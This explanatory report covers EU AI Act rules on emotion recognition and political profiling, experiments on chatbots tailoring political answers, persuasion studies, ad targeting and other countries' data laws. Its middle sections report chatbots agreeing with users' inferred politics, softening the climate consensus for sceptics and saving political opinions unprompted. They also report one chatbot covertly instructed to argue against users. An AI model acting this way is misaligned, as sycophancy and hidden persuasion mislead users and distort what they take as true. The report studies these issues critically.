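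Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 18* reproduces the list of example emotions in the Act's preamble. The list includes anger and contempt, both common in political conversations. Physical states such as pain and tiredness do not count as emotions.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) apply the definition to particular cases. Concluding that someone is happy because she is smiling is emotion recognition, but only noticing the smile is not. Software that infers emotions from how someone types uses biometric data, but software that infers them from written text, for instance to describe an article's tone, does not. The guidelines are not binding, and the CJEU has final authority to interpret the Act, but the example about text follows closely from the definition.

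A classifier that gives Jana's message about her brother a high score for anger is therefore not an emotion recognition system. The app would be one if it also inferred her anger from how hard and fast she typed.

Speech is harder to classify because services process it differently. Some convert it to text and pass only the text to the model. Any anger the model detects then comes from the words, so by the logic of the Commission's example, detecting it falls outside the definition. Others process the sound directly and can respond to a trembling voice.

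For those assistants, much depends on the word "purpose" in the definition. A provider could argue that its assistant is meant to answer questions and that adjusting to a user's tone is a side effect. But the Act's definition of "intended purpose" covers a provider's advertising as well as its instructions, so a company that promotes its voice mode as sensing users' moods would have difficulty making that argument. The European Commission also considers what a system can do. It says that if a general-purpose system can infer emotions, employers should not use it to do so at work.

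### The ban in workplaces and schools

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers argued that workers and students depend on the people who would be monitoring them, and that the science behind such systems is weak because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

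The European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include remote work, volunteers and job applicants. A call centre may use voice analysis to track its customers' anger, but not its employees'. Employers may not use software that detects a team's emotional tone from voices and faces in a video meeting. They may use emotion recognition for an employee's personal training, but only if the results do not reach the people responsible for personnel decisions or affect the employee's job.

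The exceptions are narrow. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not qualify, and the medical exception does not cover systems for detecting burnout. Students may choose to use a language-learning app that detects their emotions, but a school may not require them to use it.

The ban applies whatever the emotion is about, so it covers political feelings too. A school would break the ban if it used voice analysis to find out which pupils reacted angrily to a lesson on migration, as would a company that analysed its staff's voices for anger after an election.

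Lawyers disagree about whether the ban also covers intentions. The definition of an emotion recognition system mentions emotions and intentions, but Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* therefore reads the ban as excluding intentions, while the European Commission includes them. The difference could matter if an employer used voice analysis to predict who intended to join a strike.

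### High-risk duties and the duty to inform

Outside work and education, companies may use emotion recognition, but Annex III of the Act lists it as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data quality, document how it works and make human oversight possible. These duties also apply to systems for private use. In the European Commission's example, an autistic person who uses such a system in his own life has no duties under the Act, but the company that sells it to him does.

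A provider can avoid the high-risk duties by showing that its system poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people. A voice assistant that recorded a user's moods over months would probably be profiling them.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) therefore postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

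| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on inferring emotions at work and in education, inferring political opinions from biometric data, and harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for the systems in Annex III, including emotion recognition and election influence | 2 December 2027 |

Systems put on the market before 2 December 2027 have to meet the high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly after that date. Providers update their assistants often, so most assistants would presumably lose this exemption fairly soon, but providers and regulators may disagree about whether a new model counts as a significant change.

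Article 50(3)'s duty to inform people already applies. The omnibus gave some companies until December 2026 to label AI-generated content but did not postpone this duty. The duty falls on the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers.

When Jana talks to a voice assistant at home, she is not a deployer. If the company that runs the assistant is only its provider, nobody has to tell her that the software is inferring her emotions. The company probably counts as both provider and deployer, because it operates the service on its own servers. The omnibus supports this reading, because it refers to deployers that are also the provider of the same system.

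The omnibus also changed who enforces the rules. When one company makes both the model and the assistant, as with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the Commission's AI Office is usually the only body that supervises the company under the AI Act. If an employer uses one of these assistants, national authorities supervise the employer. Data protection authorities still enforce the GDPR, so a complaint about a single conversation could involve two or three regulators.

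### Inferring political opinions from a voice or face

Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals into categories in order to infer their political opinions, race, religion or certain other traits. The European Commission gives the example of a system that analyses the faces in people's social media photos, guesses their political orientation and sends them targeted political messages. Unlike the ban on inferring emotions, which applies only at work and in education, this ban applies in every setting and has no medical or safety exception.

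The main limit of this ban is again that it covers only biometric data. Lee and colleagues inferred Reddit users' parties from text alone, and a provider could do the same with chat histories without breaking the ban. According to the Commission, categorising people by their clothes, accessories or social media activity is not biometric categorisation either. If Jana turned on her camera while wearing a party badge, software could read the badge without using her biometric data.

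The Act also exempts a feature that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. The Commission's example is a filter that lets online shoppers try on a product using their own image. It says the exemption does not cover the political messages, because advertising does not technically require guessing people's politics from their faces.

The ban also does not cover labelling or filtering biometric datasets that a company has lawfully acquired, for example to check that a training set represents different groups equally. The omnibus added Article 4a, which lets companies use special category data to detect and correct bias in AI systems if this is strictly necessary, and requires them to delete the data afterwards. A provider could in theory use real users' party preferences to test whether its chatbot gives Green voters worse answers. But it would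 have to show that invented or anonymised data would not work, and invented users would probably be enough for this test.

### Manipulation and elections

The Act's ban on manipulative systems in Article 5(1)(a) and the entry on influencing elections in its list of high-risk uses could still apply to typed conversations, because neither depends on biometric data.

The ban on manipulation has four conditions. Someone must supply or use an AI system, and the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The result must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

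A chatbot could meet the first three conditions in a political conversation. Suppose it had recorded that Jana was scared of the police and repeatedly used false stories about arrests to turn her against a party. The European Commission says messages tailored to a person's data or weaknesses can be a manipulative technique. It also accepts that a system can learn such techniques without anyone intending it to, for example from its training data.

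The ban's condition about harm is the main obstacle. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and treats wider harm to society as something that can accompany these. Voting for a different party is not one of these harms, so the ban would probably not apply if the chatbot changed Jana's vote, even by deceiving her. It would be more likely to apply if a chatbot encouraged an angry user to attack a politician. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret all the bans narrowly, because they carry the highest fines.

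Ordinary mistakes do not normally count as deception if the provider has warned users and taken precautions. The Commission is less lenient about systems intended for or deployed in sensitive contexts, including elections. A company that offered a chatbot specifically for voting advice would therefore have more trouble excusing the chatbot's false statements.

Annex III also lists AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It exempts tools that voters are not directly exposed to, such as software for organising a campaign's logistics. Whether a system is covered depends on the purpose its provider states in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. No major provider sells its assistant as a tool for changing votes, so an ordinary assistant falls outside the entry even when a user asks it whom to vote for.

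A party that built a canvassing chatbot on a commercial model could bring the same technology within the entry, and would then have the duties of a high-risk provider from December 2027. Under the omnibus, the original provider must help with technical information unless it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Paid political messages may also fall under the EU's law on political advertising.

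### Four cases compared

| Case | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| A user types that she is furious with a minister | No emotion rule applies; the provider has to make clear that she is talking to an AI | The message reveals political opinions, so the provider needs an Article 9 exception |
| She says the same words aloud | If the system infers anger from her voice, a duty to inform her now and high-risk duties from 2 December 2027; otherwise as for typing | As for typing, and the recording is also personal data |
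| An employer's chatbot scores staff mood | Banned if it uses voices, faces or typing rhythm; if it uses only text, probably high-risk from 2 December 2027 as staff monitoring | The employer needs a legal basis for the scores, and an Article 9 exception if chats reveal politics |
| A voice assistant guesses a user's party from her accent | Banned since 2 February 2025 | The guess is political-opinion data, even if it is wrong |

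In the first two cases, the AI Act protects the less revealing information. Jana's tone shows that she is angry, but only her words show that she is angry with a minister, and the words matter most under the GDPR. An anger score on its own might be ordinary personal data, because a provider would struggle to infer her politics from tone alone. It would probably become sensitive data once the provider stored it next to the sentence about the minister.

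Some employers might try to avoid the ban in the third case by reporting only an average mood for each team. The European Commission accepts that a system can measure the general noise and mood of a crowd without inferring any individual's emotions. But a chatbot talks to one employee at a time, so it would have to score each employee's mood before calculating the average. Employers could argue more convincingly that their chatbot reads only text.

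Annex III of the AI Act, which lists high-risk systems, separately includes those that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, whether or not they use biometric data. The GDPR already applies too, and employers could rarely rely on consent because workers can't easily refuse them. The AI Act also allows member states to protect workers more strictly.

The European Commission lists a system that claims to deduce race from a voice among its examples of banned practices, but the accent case is harder if a company works in several steps. Speech software may need to recognise a regional accent to understand the words, so accent recognition could be a technically necessary feature of the service. If another program later combined the region with Jana's chats about cargo bikes to guess her party, the company could claim that it had used her accent only for transcription, but that defence would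 be weak if the guess depended on the accent.

A general assistant might also adapt its answers to a user's accent even if nobody designed it to. The Commission describes the ban as applying to systems whose objective is to infer one of the listed traits, so the ban might not cover an unplanned guess. The GDPR would still cover that guess, regardless of the company's intentions.

### Should the rules cover text?

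Some legal commentators find the definition's boundaries unclear. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* calls defining the scope of the ban "not entirely straightforward". Text is fairly clearly excluded from the high-risk listing and the duty to inform, because both rules use the term "emotion recognition system", whose definition requires biometric data.

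The workplace ban is more open to dispute. Article 5(1)(f) refers only to AI systems that "infer emotions" and does not mention biometric data. The European Commission limits the ban to biometric data, arguing that its scope should be similar to that of the Act's other rules on emotions. A worker whose employer scored her typed messages for emotion could ask a court to apply the text as written, arguing that she depends on her employer just as much when she types as when she speaks. The employer could answer that the preamble discusses the ban in terms of biometric data and that courts should narrowly interpret bans that carry such high fines.

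There are also practical reasons for leaving text out. Many companies use software that sorts complaints by how angry they sound, and moderators use similar tools to find threats. Any good chatbot has to recognise that a user who writes "I'm scared" is scared. If this counted as emotion recognition, nearly every chatbot would be high-risk, and the label would no longer be limited to the more intrusive systems. People also have more control over what they write than over their faces or voices.

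The case for including text is particularly strong for political feelings, because a typed message usually reveals the target of a person's anger as well as the anger. People also control their words less than the argument for excluding text assumes. Someone who asks for help with a letter to her landlord may not expect the software to record her mood. A long chat history could show how her feelings about a government changed over months, which a single voice clip could not.

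The scientific objection to emotion recognition applies less clearly to text. In comments to the Dutch data protection authority on the workplace ban, the American privacy organisation EPIC (2024) objected to the technology because of a "complete lack of scientific evidence that these systems work", as Biometric Update's *Emotion recognition tech violates EU fundamental rights* reports. This argument is strong against software that infers anger from heart rate or skin moisture. It is weaker against a model that reads "I'm furious", although such a model can still misread sarcasm. EPIC also argues that these systems violate fundamental rights. If the concern is that an employer or a company should not monitor what people feel, it matters little whether the software reads a face or a message, and more accurate software makes the intrusion worse.

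When lawmakers reopened the Act in 2026 for the omnibus, they added two bans on AI-generated sexual images but left the definition of emotion recognition unchanged.

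## What happens when a user's politics shape the answers and advertisements they get?

Chatbots often shift their answers towards what they know of a user's politics, although the shift depends on the topic and differs widely between companies. In experiments, tailoring arguments to a person's politics has usually made them little more persuasive. EU law forbids online platforms to target ads using people's political profiles, while OpenAI and Meta have announced their own exclusions, which leave some gaps.

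### How an answer adapts without anyone asking

A model calculates each reply from all the text it receives, including the latest question, the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), earlier messages in the chat, any custom instructions the user has written and whatever the memory feature has stored. Even if nobody has written a rule about Green voters, adding "votes Green" to that text changes which words are likely in an answer about heating laws, just as adding "works as a plumber" would.

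To train a chatbot, developers ask people to rank several answers to the same prompt, train a second model to predict those rankings, and adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the chatbot also learns to agree, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

### ChatGPT and two invented voters

Karadal and Kekülluoglu (2025) tested the effect of stored information in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*. They invented two Americans, one with typically Republican views and one with typically Democratic views. For each, they gave ChatGPT four statements, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. They put the statements in the custom instructions in one version of the test and in ChatGPT's memory in another. They then asked eight questions in new chats and compared the answers with those from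 an account that had neither.

When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT told the Republican with custom instructions to secure the border, finish physical barriers and set term limits for Congress. It told the Democrat to invest in clean energy and end gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. Even when asked how to improve the world, it included church programmes and border security in the Republican's answer. Its answers on how climate change affects the world were nearly the same for everyone, and its choice of news stories showed no political pattern.

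The researchers also measured how many words each pair of answers shared, using Jaccard similarity:

J = (words that appear in both answers) / (words that appear in either answer)

The closest match, at 0.32, was between the Democrat with custom instructions and the account without any political information. Karadal and Kekülluoglu think this suggests ChatGPT leans left by default. But the Republican's answers from memory and from custom instructions scored only 0.23 against each other, slightly less than the 0.24 between the Republican's and the Democrat's answers from memory. The measure therefore cannot separate the effect of politics from ordinary variation between replies. The researchers also asked most questions only once per version, so the differences in content are better evidence.

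The test also shows that ChatGPT, at least with the GPT-4o model of the time, could save a political opinion without being told to. After eight messages about abortion, it stored a note beginning "Strongly supports abortion rights". But it countered the Republican's 20 messages against diversity programmes and ten expressing concern about vaccines, and stored those views only when the researchers told it to.

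### Two weeks of real conversations

Invented voters state their views more neatly than most people do. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, asking whatever they normally would and averaging 90 messages each. Two models then guessed each student's politics from the conversations. The students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's guesses at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%.

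Each student also read pairs of short policy explanations on ten topics, such as immigration and taxes. A model had written one explanation in each pair with access to the student's chat history and the other without it. The students rated how closely each text matched their own views, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar).

Adding the chat history made no significant difference on average, but the match improved when the model had guessed the student's politics correctly. Ratings were about a quarter of a point higher with GPT-4.1 Mini, and 0.4 higher with Claude, when the guess was very accurate than when the model made no guess. These differences are modest, and the researchers could not assign accurate guesses at random, so students whose politics were easy to guess may have differed in other ways too.

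Memory had a larger effect in a separate test of personal advice. The researchers took ten situations in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, and counted how often a model failed to suggest any fault. Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to in 30% of cases. Adding a short memory profile of the user raised that rate by 45 percentage points, and raised Claude Sonnet 4's by 33 points. GPT-5.1's rate did not change significantly. Jain and colleagues did not test memory profiles on the political questions, so it is uncertain whether a stored line about someone's vote would affect those answers as strongly.

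### 7,500 scripted conversations

Timoneda (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned opinion through seven messages of small talk, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Since the users were otherwise identical, any systematic difference in the answers came from the opinion. Timoneda ran 50 conversations on each of six systems for every combination of topic and opinion.

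Two language models scored the answers from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). They classified 94% of the answers the same way, and in a sample, 78% of the scores were within a point of a human coder's. Timoneda counted a balanced summary that expressed no view as declining to take a position.

| System | Abortion answers that took no position | Lowest and highest average position across groups of users |
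|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 and 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate in the few answers given |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 and 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 and 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 and 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | None |

GPT answered nearly everyone and adapted to them, telling strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offering strong conservatives a compromise. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. When Grok took a position, it gave conservatives an answer they would like and liberals one in the middle. The figures for every system except GPT rest on fewer than 200 answers that took a position. The estimate of how far Claude's position moved rests on 65, and it did not hold up in Timoneda's checks for differences in which users got an answer.

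An assistant can also reveal a political position before anyone asks for it. DeepSeek and Mistral usually declined to give one when asked directly, but their replies to the earlier small talk had already shifted towards the user's views.

All six systems adapted to the user on a harmless question, whether pineapple belongs on pizza. None adapted on Nazism, which every system condemned even when talking to a sympathiser. Four also kept the same position on climate change regardless of the user's views. Gemma gave accurate answers about the climate but took a position in only about half of its replies to sceptics. Grok rated the scientific consensus at 9.6 out of 10 for a user who had revealed nothing, but its answers to strong sceptics averaged 6.8. It was also the only system whose answers about guns changed with the user's views on abortion.

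These results can change with a new release. Grok 3, which Timoneda tested in February 2026, adapted to both liberals and conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. If declining to answer counts as a neutral 5, the two versions have similar averages, 5.1 and 4.7, so a test that reported only the average would have missed the change.

According to Timoneda, neither OpenAI's published rules for its models nor Anthropic's statement on political even-handedness, as of July 2026, covered how to treat a user whose politics the system had inferred. Timoneda tested the commercial models through developer interfaces, so ChatGPT or Claude with a real user's memory might behave differently. The scripted users also stated their opinions outright, so the experiment is a better guide to how a chatbot would respond after Jana's message about her vote than after her chats about lentils.

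### Does knowing someone's politics make persuasion work better?

An assistant that adapts to a user's political views usually gives answers that agree with them, whereas a campaign might want the same information to change the user's mind.

The largest experiment on this suggests that tailoring answers to a user makes a chatbot only slightly more persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models, which was instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

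Researchers tried three ways of personalising a chatbot's arguments. One gave the model the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it. The other two also used traits such as age, ideology and party to train the model or select its replies. Without personalisation, a conversation moved opinions by about 8.5 points. Personalisation added 0.43 points, or about 5% of that effect, and no method added more than one point.

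Telling a model to provide information helped more, increasing its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Training a model specifically to persuade increased the effect by as much as 51%. The same methods made the models less accurate. In a follow-up with GPT-4o a month later, between 36% and 42% of the shift in opinion remained.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an election study by Lin and colleagues (2025) in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and tailored its case to their stated preferences. Support for the model's candidate rose by two to three points out of 100, and about a third of the effect lasted a month. In Canada and Poland the shifts averaged about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Supplying facts was again among the best predictors of persuasion. Participants knew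 that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so the results may not carry over to ordinary chats.

Smaller studies have produced conflicting results on personalisation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that messages tailored to individuals did no better than one generic message. By contrast, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes debates in which personal information seemed to help. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* reports that the odds of greater agreement after the debate rose by 81.2%, and that GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time. The two figures are equivalent, because odds of 1.81 to 1 equal a probability of 64.4%. They compare a personalised model with humans, so they do not by themselves isolate what the personal information added.

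Whether personalisation appears effective can depend on what it is compared with. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes three political experiments in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy when researchers analysed the conversations afterwards. In a fourth, they added a group that received no personalised answers, and the advantage did not hold up.

Knowing people's politics may be more useful for deciding whom to approach, and with which argument, than for wording the argument. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining every technique shifted opinions by 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had initially disagreed. Lin and colleagues also found that their chatbots moved opponents more than supporters. A campaign that knew who disagreed could concentrate on them, and the small effect of tailored wording does not include that advantage.

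### Persuasion that nobody notices

All these experiments paid people to discuss politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports what happens when people use a chatbot as they please. The researchers built a chatbot service and had 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that had access to their position on universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) and instructions to argue against that position in passing whenever the subject came up naturally.

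The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Open persuasion in a single conversation, held during a survey at the end, moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much, among participants who had used the unmodified chatbot. When the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote, they estimated an effect of 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion and 21 points for the open conversation. The 1-point effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

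The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few opportunities to mention basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the modified chatbot had seen it do so. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested conversation topics on the home page, but 40% still never saw a mention. When they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar instructions, the effect was 0.168, so the instructions could work once the subject came up.

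Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. That is a fair conclusion about one subject that few people care about, studied over eight weeks. It is less reassuring for someone like Jana, who raises politics herself and would give a chatbot more chances to influence her. A provider could also try to influence users for years, and a one-point shift, if real, could decide a close election.

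Users may be harder to persuade if they suspect bias. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people discussed a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. Telling them in a short message that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. People might be less suspicious of an assistant that had agreed with them for months, though the experiment did not test that.

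### When adaptation helps and when it misleads

Jana wants some adaptation and might find it tiresome to repeat how she votes in every chat. People who fill in custom instructions have explicitly asked for continuity between chats. An answer about a new housing law is also more useful to a tenant if it focuses on tenants.

Tailoring answers to a user's politics becomes a problem when it changes what an assistant presents as true or reasonable. If Jana asks whether a heating law has reduced emissions, the correct answer does not depend on how she votes. Grok's replies to climate sceptics show how an assistant can get this wrong. Many questions are less clear-cut, such as "What are the biggest problems in the world?", because any short list reflects someone's priorities.

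Critics fear echo chambers, in which people mostly meet views they already hold. A chatbot could isolate readers more than a newspaper does, because each reader gets a separate text and cannot compare it with a neighbour's. The evidence so far shows that answers adapt to the user, but none of the three studies measured whether this hardened users' opinions. Jain and colleagues list this as a question for later research.

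Profiling that users can't see is a problem even if it doesn't change their opinions. Timoneda points out that someone who gets a balanced answer can't know that a user with other views got a partisan one. A user whose politics the model has guessed wrongly, like Jana's neighbour, might conclude that the chatbot is biased.

### Advertisements in ChatGPT and Meta's apps

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. The ads are labelled and appear below the answer. OpenAI said it would choose them based on the topic of the conversation and, for users who allow personalisation, their past chats and earlier responses to ads. It promised that ads would not influence answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. It also said it would not show ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health,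 mental health and politics.

That exclusion concerns where an ad appears, so Jana should see no ad beneath her question about coalitions. But it does not clearly prevent her old chats about the Greens from affecting which ad she sees the next day under a question about holidays.

In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about political views, religion, health, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show ads. This list is close to the GDPR's special categories. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

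Meta's exclusion covers the use of political topics wherever the ad appears, so it is broader than OpenAI's in this respect. But it depends on software recognising a conversation as political, and chats about cargo bikes and insulation would probably be classed as ordinary interests. An advertiser who wanted to reach likely Green voters could target people interested in both.

### What EU law forbids

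The *Digital Services Act*, the EU's main law on online platforms, is stricter than either promise. Article 26(3) bans platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses special category data. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal traits, such as interests or behaviour. Unlike the GDPR's rules, this ban has no exception for consent, so Jana could not agree to political targeting.

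The ban in Article 26(3) covers only "online platforms", which are services that store what users provide and spread it to the public. Facebook and Instagram clearly qualify. ChatGPT is a harder case because a private chat is not spread to the public, although shared links and other public features might bring parts of the service within the definition. If the ban did not apply, a company would still need a user's explicit consent under the GDPR to choose ads based on their politics.

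Article 26(3) also allows contextual advertising. A bicycle insurer's ad under a question about cargo bikes may depend only on the words of that question, with no profile of the person. The more past chats a company uses to choose the ad, the harder it is to call the choice contextual.

A separate law, Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, has applied in full since October 2025. It covers messages that parties, candidates and other political actors publish or pay for, and paid messages designed to influence a vote or a law. Anyone who uses personal data to target these messages online must have collected the data from the person targeted and obtained their explicit consent specifically for political advertising. Even with that consent, profiling with special category data is forbidden. So a party could not pay to target Jana with ads based on her telling a chatbot that she votes Green.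 Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU rather than apply the new rules.

An ordinary chatbot answer, even if it favours a party, is not political advertising, because no one has paid for it. The law on political advertising would become relevant if a party paid to place its message in or beside the answers.

### Political labels on X

The clearest alleged breach of the advertising ban involves the social network X. In June 2025, the research organisation AI Forensics revealed that X let advertisers target or exclude people by labels tied to protected traits. For example, according to *Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026), the energy company TotalEnergies excluded users interested in Green politicians, and the European Commission excluded people under labels such as "fascist" and "communist" from its campaigns. Nine non-governmental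 organisations complained to the national authorities that enforce the Digital Services Act.

Excluding people from an ad depends on political profiles, as targeting them does, because X has to check everyone's labels to decide who sees the ad.

Labels of this kind are easy to find and remove. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also examined the system X uses to suggest accounts to follow, which had no political label. Yet one of the numerical patterns it had learned from users' behaviour matched their position from left to right. After the researchers removed that pattern, the suggestions became more politically diverse and no less relevant. To find it, they had to estimate the politics of many users, which a platform could hardly do without breaking the GDPR. Software that picks ads from chat histories could learn a similar pattern, and people who wanted to complain would find no political label among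 the options offered to advertisers.

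## Do other countries protect political opinions in the same way?

No, protection varies by country. The United Kingdom, Brazil and South Korea name political opinions in their lists of sensitive data, and so does the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. Japan protects "creed", which probably includes politics. China's list leaves political opinions out, and India has no such list. Roughly twenty American states had a general privacy law at the start of 2026, and none of those laws names political opinions. A provider that receives the message "I vote Green" therefore needs a special justification to process it in London or Seoul, but in San Francisco it can treat the message much like non-sensitive data.

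The table gives the wording of each law, in translation for Brazil, South Korea, Japan and China.

| Law | Wording closest to politics | What a company needs |
|---|---|---|
| UK: UK GDPR, Article 9 | Data "revealing political opinions" | Explicit consent or another listed exception |
| Council of Europe: Convention 108+, Article 6 | Data used "for the information they reveal" about political opinions | Extra safeguards in each country's own law |
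| Brazil: General Data Protection Law (2018), Articles 5 and 11 | "Political opinion" and membership of a political organisation | Specific, prominent consent or a listed exception |
| South Korea: Personal Information Protection Act, Article 23 | Ideology, belief, "political opinions", joining or leaving a party | Separate consent, or a law that requires or allows the use |
| Japan: Act on the Protection of Personal Information, Article 2 | "Creed" | Consent before acquiring the data, with exceptions |
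| China: Personal Information Protection Law (2021), Article 28 | "Religious beliefs" and "specific identity"; politics not listed | Separate consent if the data count as sensitive |
| India: Digital Personal Data Protection Act (2023) | No sensitive categories | Consent or a listed use, as for any personal data |
| California: Consumer Privacy Act | "Religious or philosophical beliefs" | No consent; users can limit some uses of listed data |
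| Virginia, Colorado, Texas and most other US state laws | "Religious beliefs" | Consent for listed data, which leaves out politics |

"Creed" is the least clear of these terms. Japan's regulator interprets it as covering both thought and faith. The rules Japan adopted in 2019 for data from the EU also support a broad reading. They add sex life, sexual orientation and trade union membership to the Japanese list but not political opinions, presumably because Japan and the EU thought "creed" already covered those opinions.

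### Does typing a sentence count as consent?

The UK kept the GDPR's ban and its exceptions when it left the EU. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, says in its guidance for campaigners, *Special category data*, that people giving explicit consent must confirm it in words that refer to the type of sensitive data. Jana's question about coalitions doesn't do this, so a British provider could hardly treat it as explicit consent.

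Japan's regulator takes nearly the opposite view. Under its guidelines, someone who gives a company sensitive information directly has thereby agreed that the company may acquire it. A user in Japan who typed "I vote Green" would therefore have consented. Jana's brother would not have consented to the message about him, because he didn't give the company the information himself. In June 2023 the regulator warned OpenAI not to acquire sensitive information about users or anyone else without consent, and told it to delete or de-identify any it found before using the text for training.

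South Korea requires consent separate from agreement to a service's general terms. Brazil's exceptions include the exercise of rights under a contract, which a provider might invoke to answer Jana. They do not include legitimate interests, so training is difficult to justify. In July 2024 Brazil's regulator suspended Meta's use of public posts to train AI, partly on this ground, and lifted the suspension in late August after Meta agreed to changes.

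The Indian government's 2019 data protection bill listed "religious or political belief or affiliation" as sensitive, but the Act that Parliament passed in 2023 has no such categories. It lets a company use data that someone volunteers for a stated purpose, unless she objects. This would cover answering Jana's question, but probably not training on it. The government may also consider the "risk to electoral democracy" when it decides which companies have additional duties under the Act. Most of the Act's obligations are due to start in May 2027, under rules published in November 2025. Until then, companies follow rules from 2011 that protect passwords, health and sexual orientation but not political opinions.

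In China, a user could argue that political remarks are sensitive even though the law does not list them. The law's definition of sensitive information covers any information whose leak or illegal use could easily harm someone's dignity or personal safety, and a message about a banned organisation fits that description well.

### The British exception for political parties

In the UK, political parties have the largest exception to the rules that apply to ordinary companies. The *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) allows any registered political party to process data revealing political opinions without consent if it needs the data for its political activities, which include campaigning, fundraising, surveys and casework. The exception does not apply if the processing is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress, and the party must stop within a reasonable time when a person objects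 in writing.

The ICO accepts that the data may come from the person, somebody else or an inference. A British party could therefore run a canvassing chatbot and, if Jana told it that her brother supported a rival, record his politics on her word alone, and he could object only if he found out. The exception for non-profit bodies, which the EU and the UK share, is much narrower because it would not cover someone with no connection to the party.

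A chatbot provider is not a registered party, so it cannot use the exception itself. It could process voters' messages on the party's instructions, but would need another justification to train its own models on them. The party also has to show that it needs to know people's opinions. If it could run the same campaign without knowing them, the exception does not apply.

### Whether a guess counts

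The ICO's test for inferences is close to the narrow reading of the GDPR, under which everyday chats are ordinary data until somebody draws a political conclusion from them. The CJEU's recent rulings do not bind British courts, so the regulator has more room to take this view. Under the ICO's *What is special category data?*, inferred information counts as sensitive if the organisation intends to make the inference or to treat someone differently because of it, whether or not the inference is correct. One of the ICO's examples is a social media company that infers users' political beliefs to choose adverts and news stories for them.

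Under this test, a British provider could store Jana's chats about cargo bikes as ordinary data. The provider would need an Article 9 exception once it designed its memory feature to label her a probable Green voter, or to adapt answers to that label. The test works less well when a model shifts its answers without anyone planning it, as in Timoneda's experiments, because both of the ICO's conditions depend on what the company intends.

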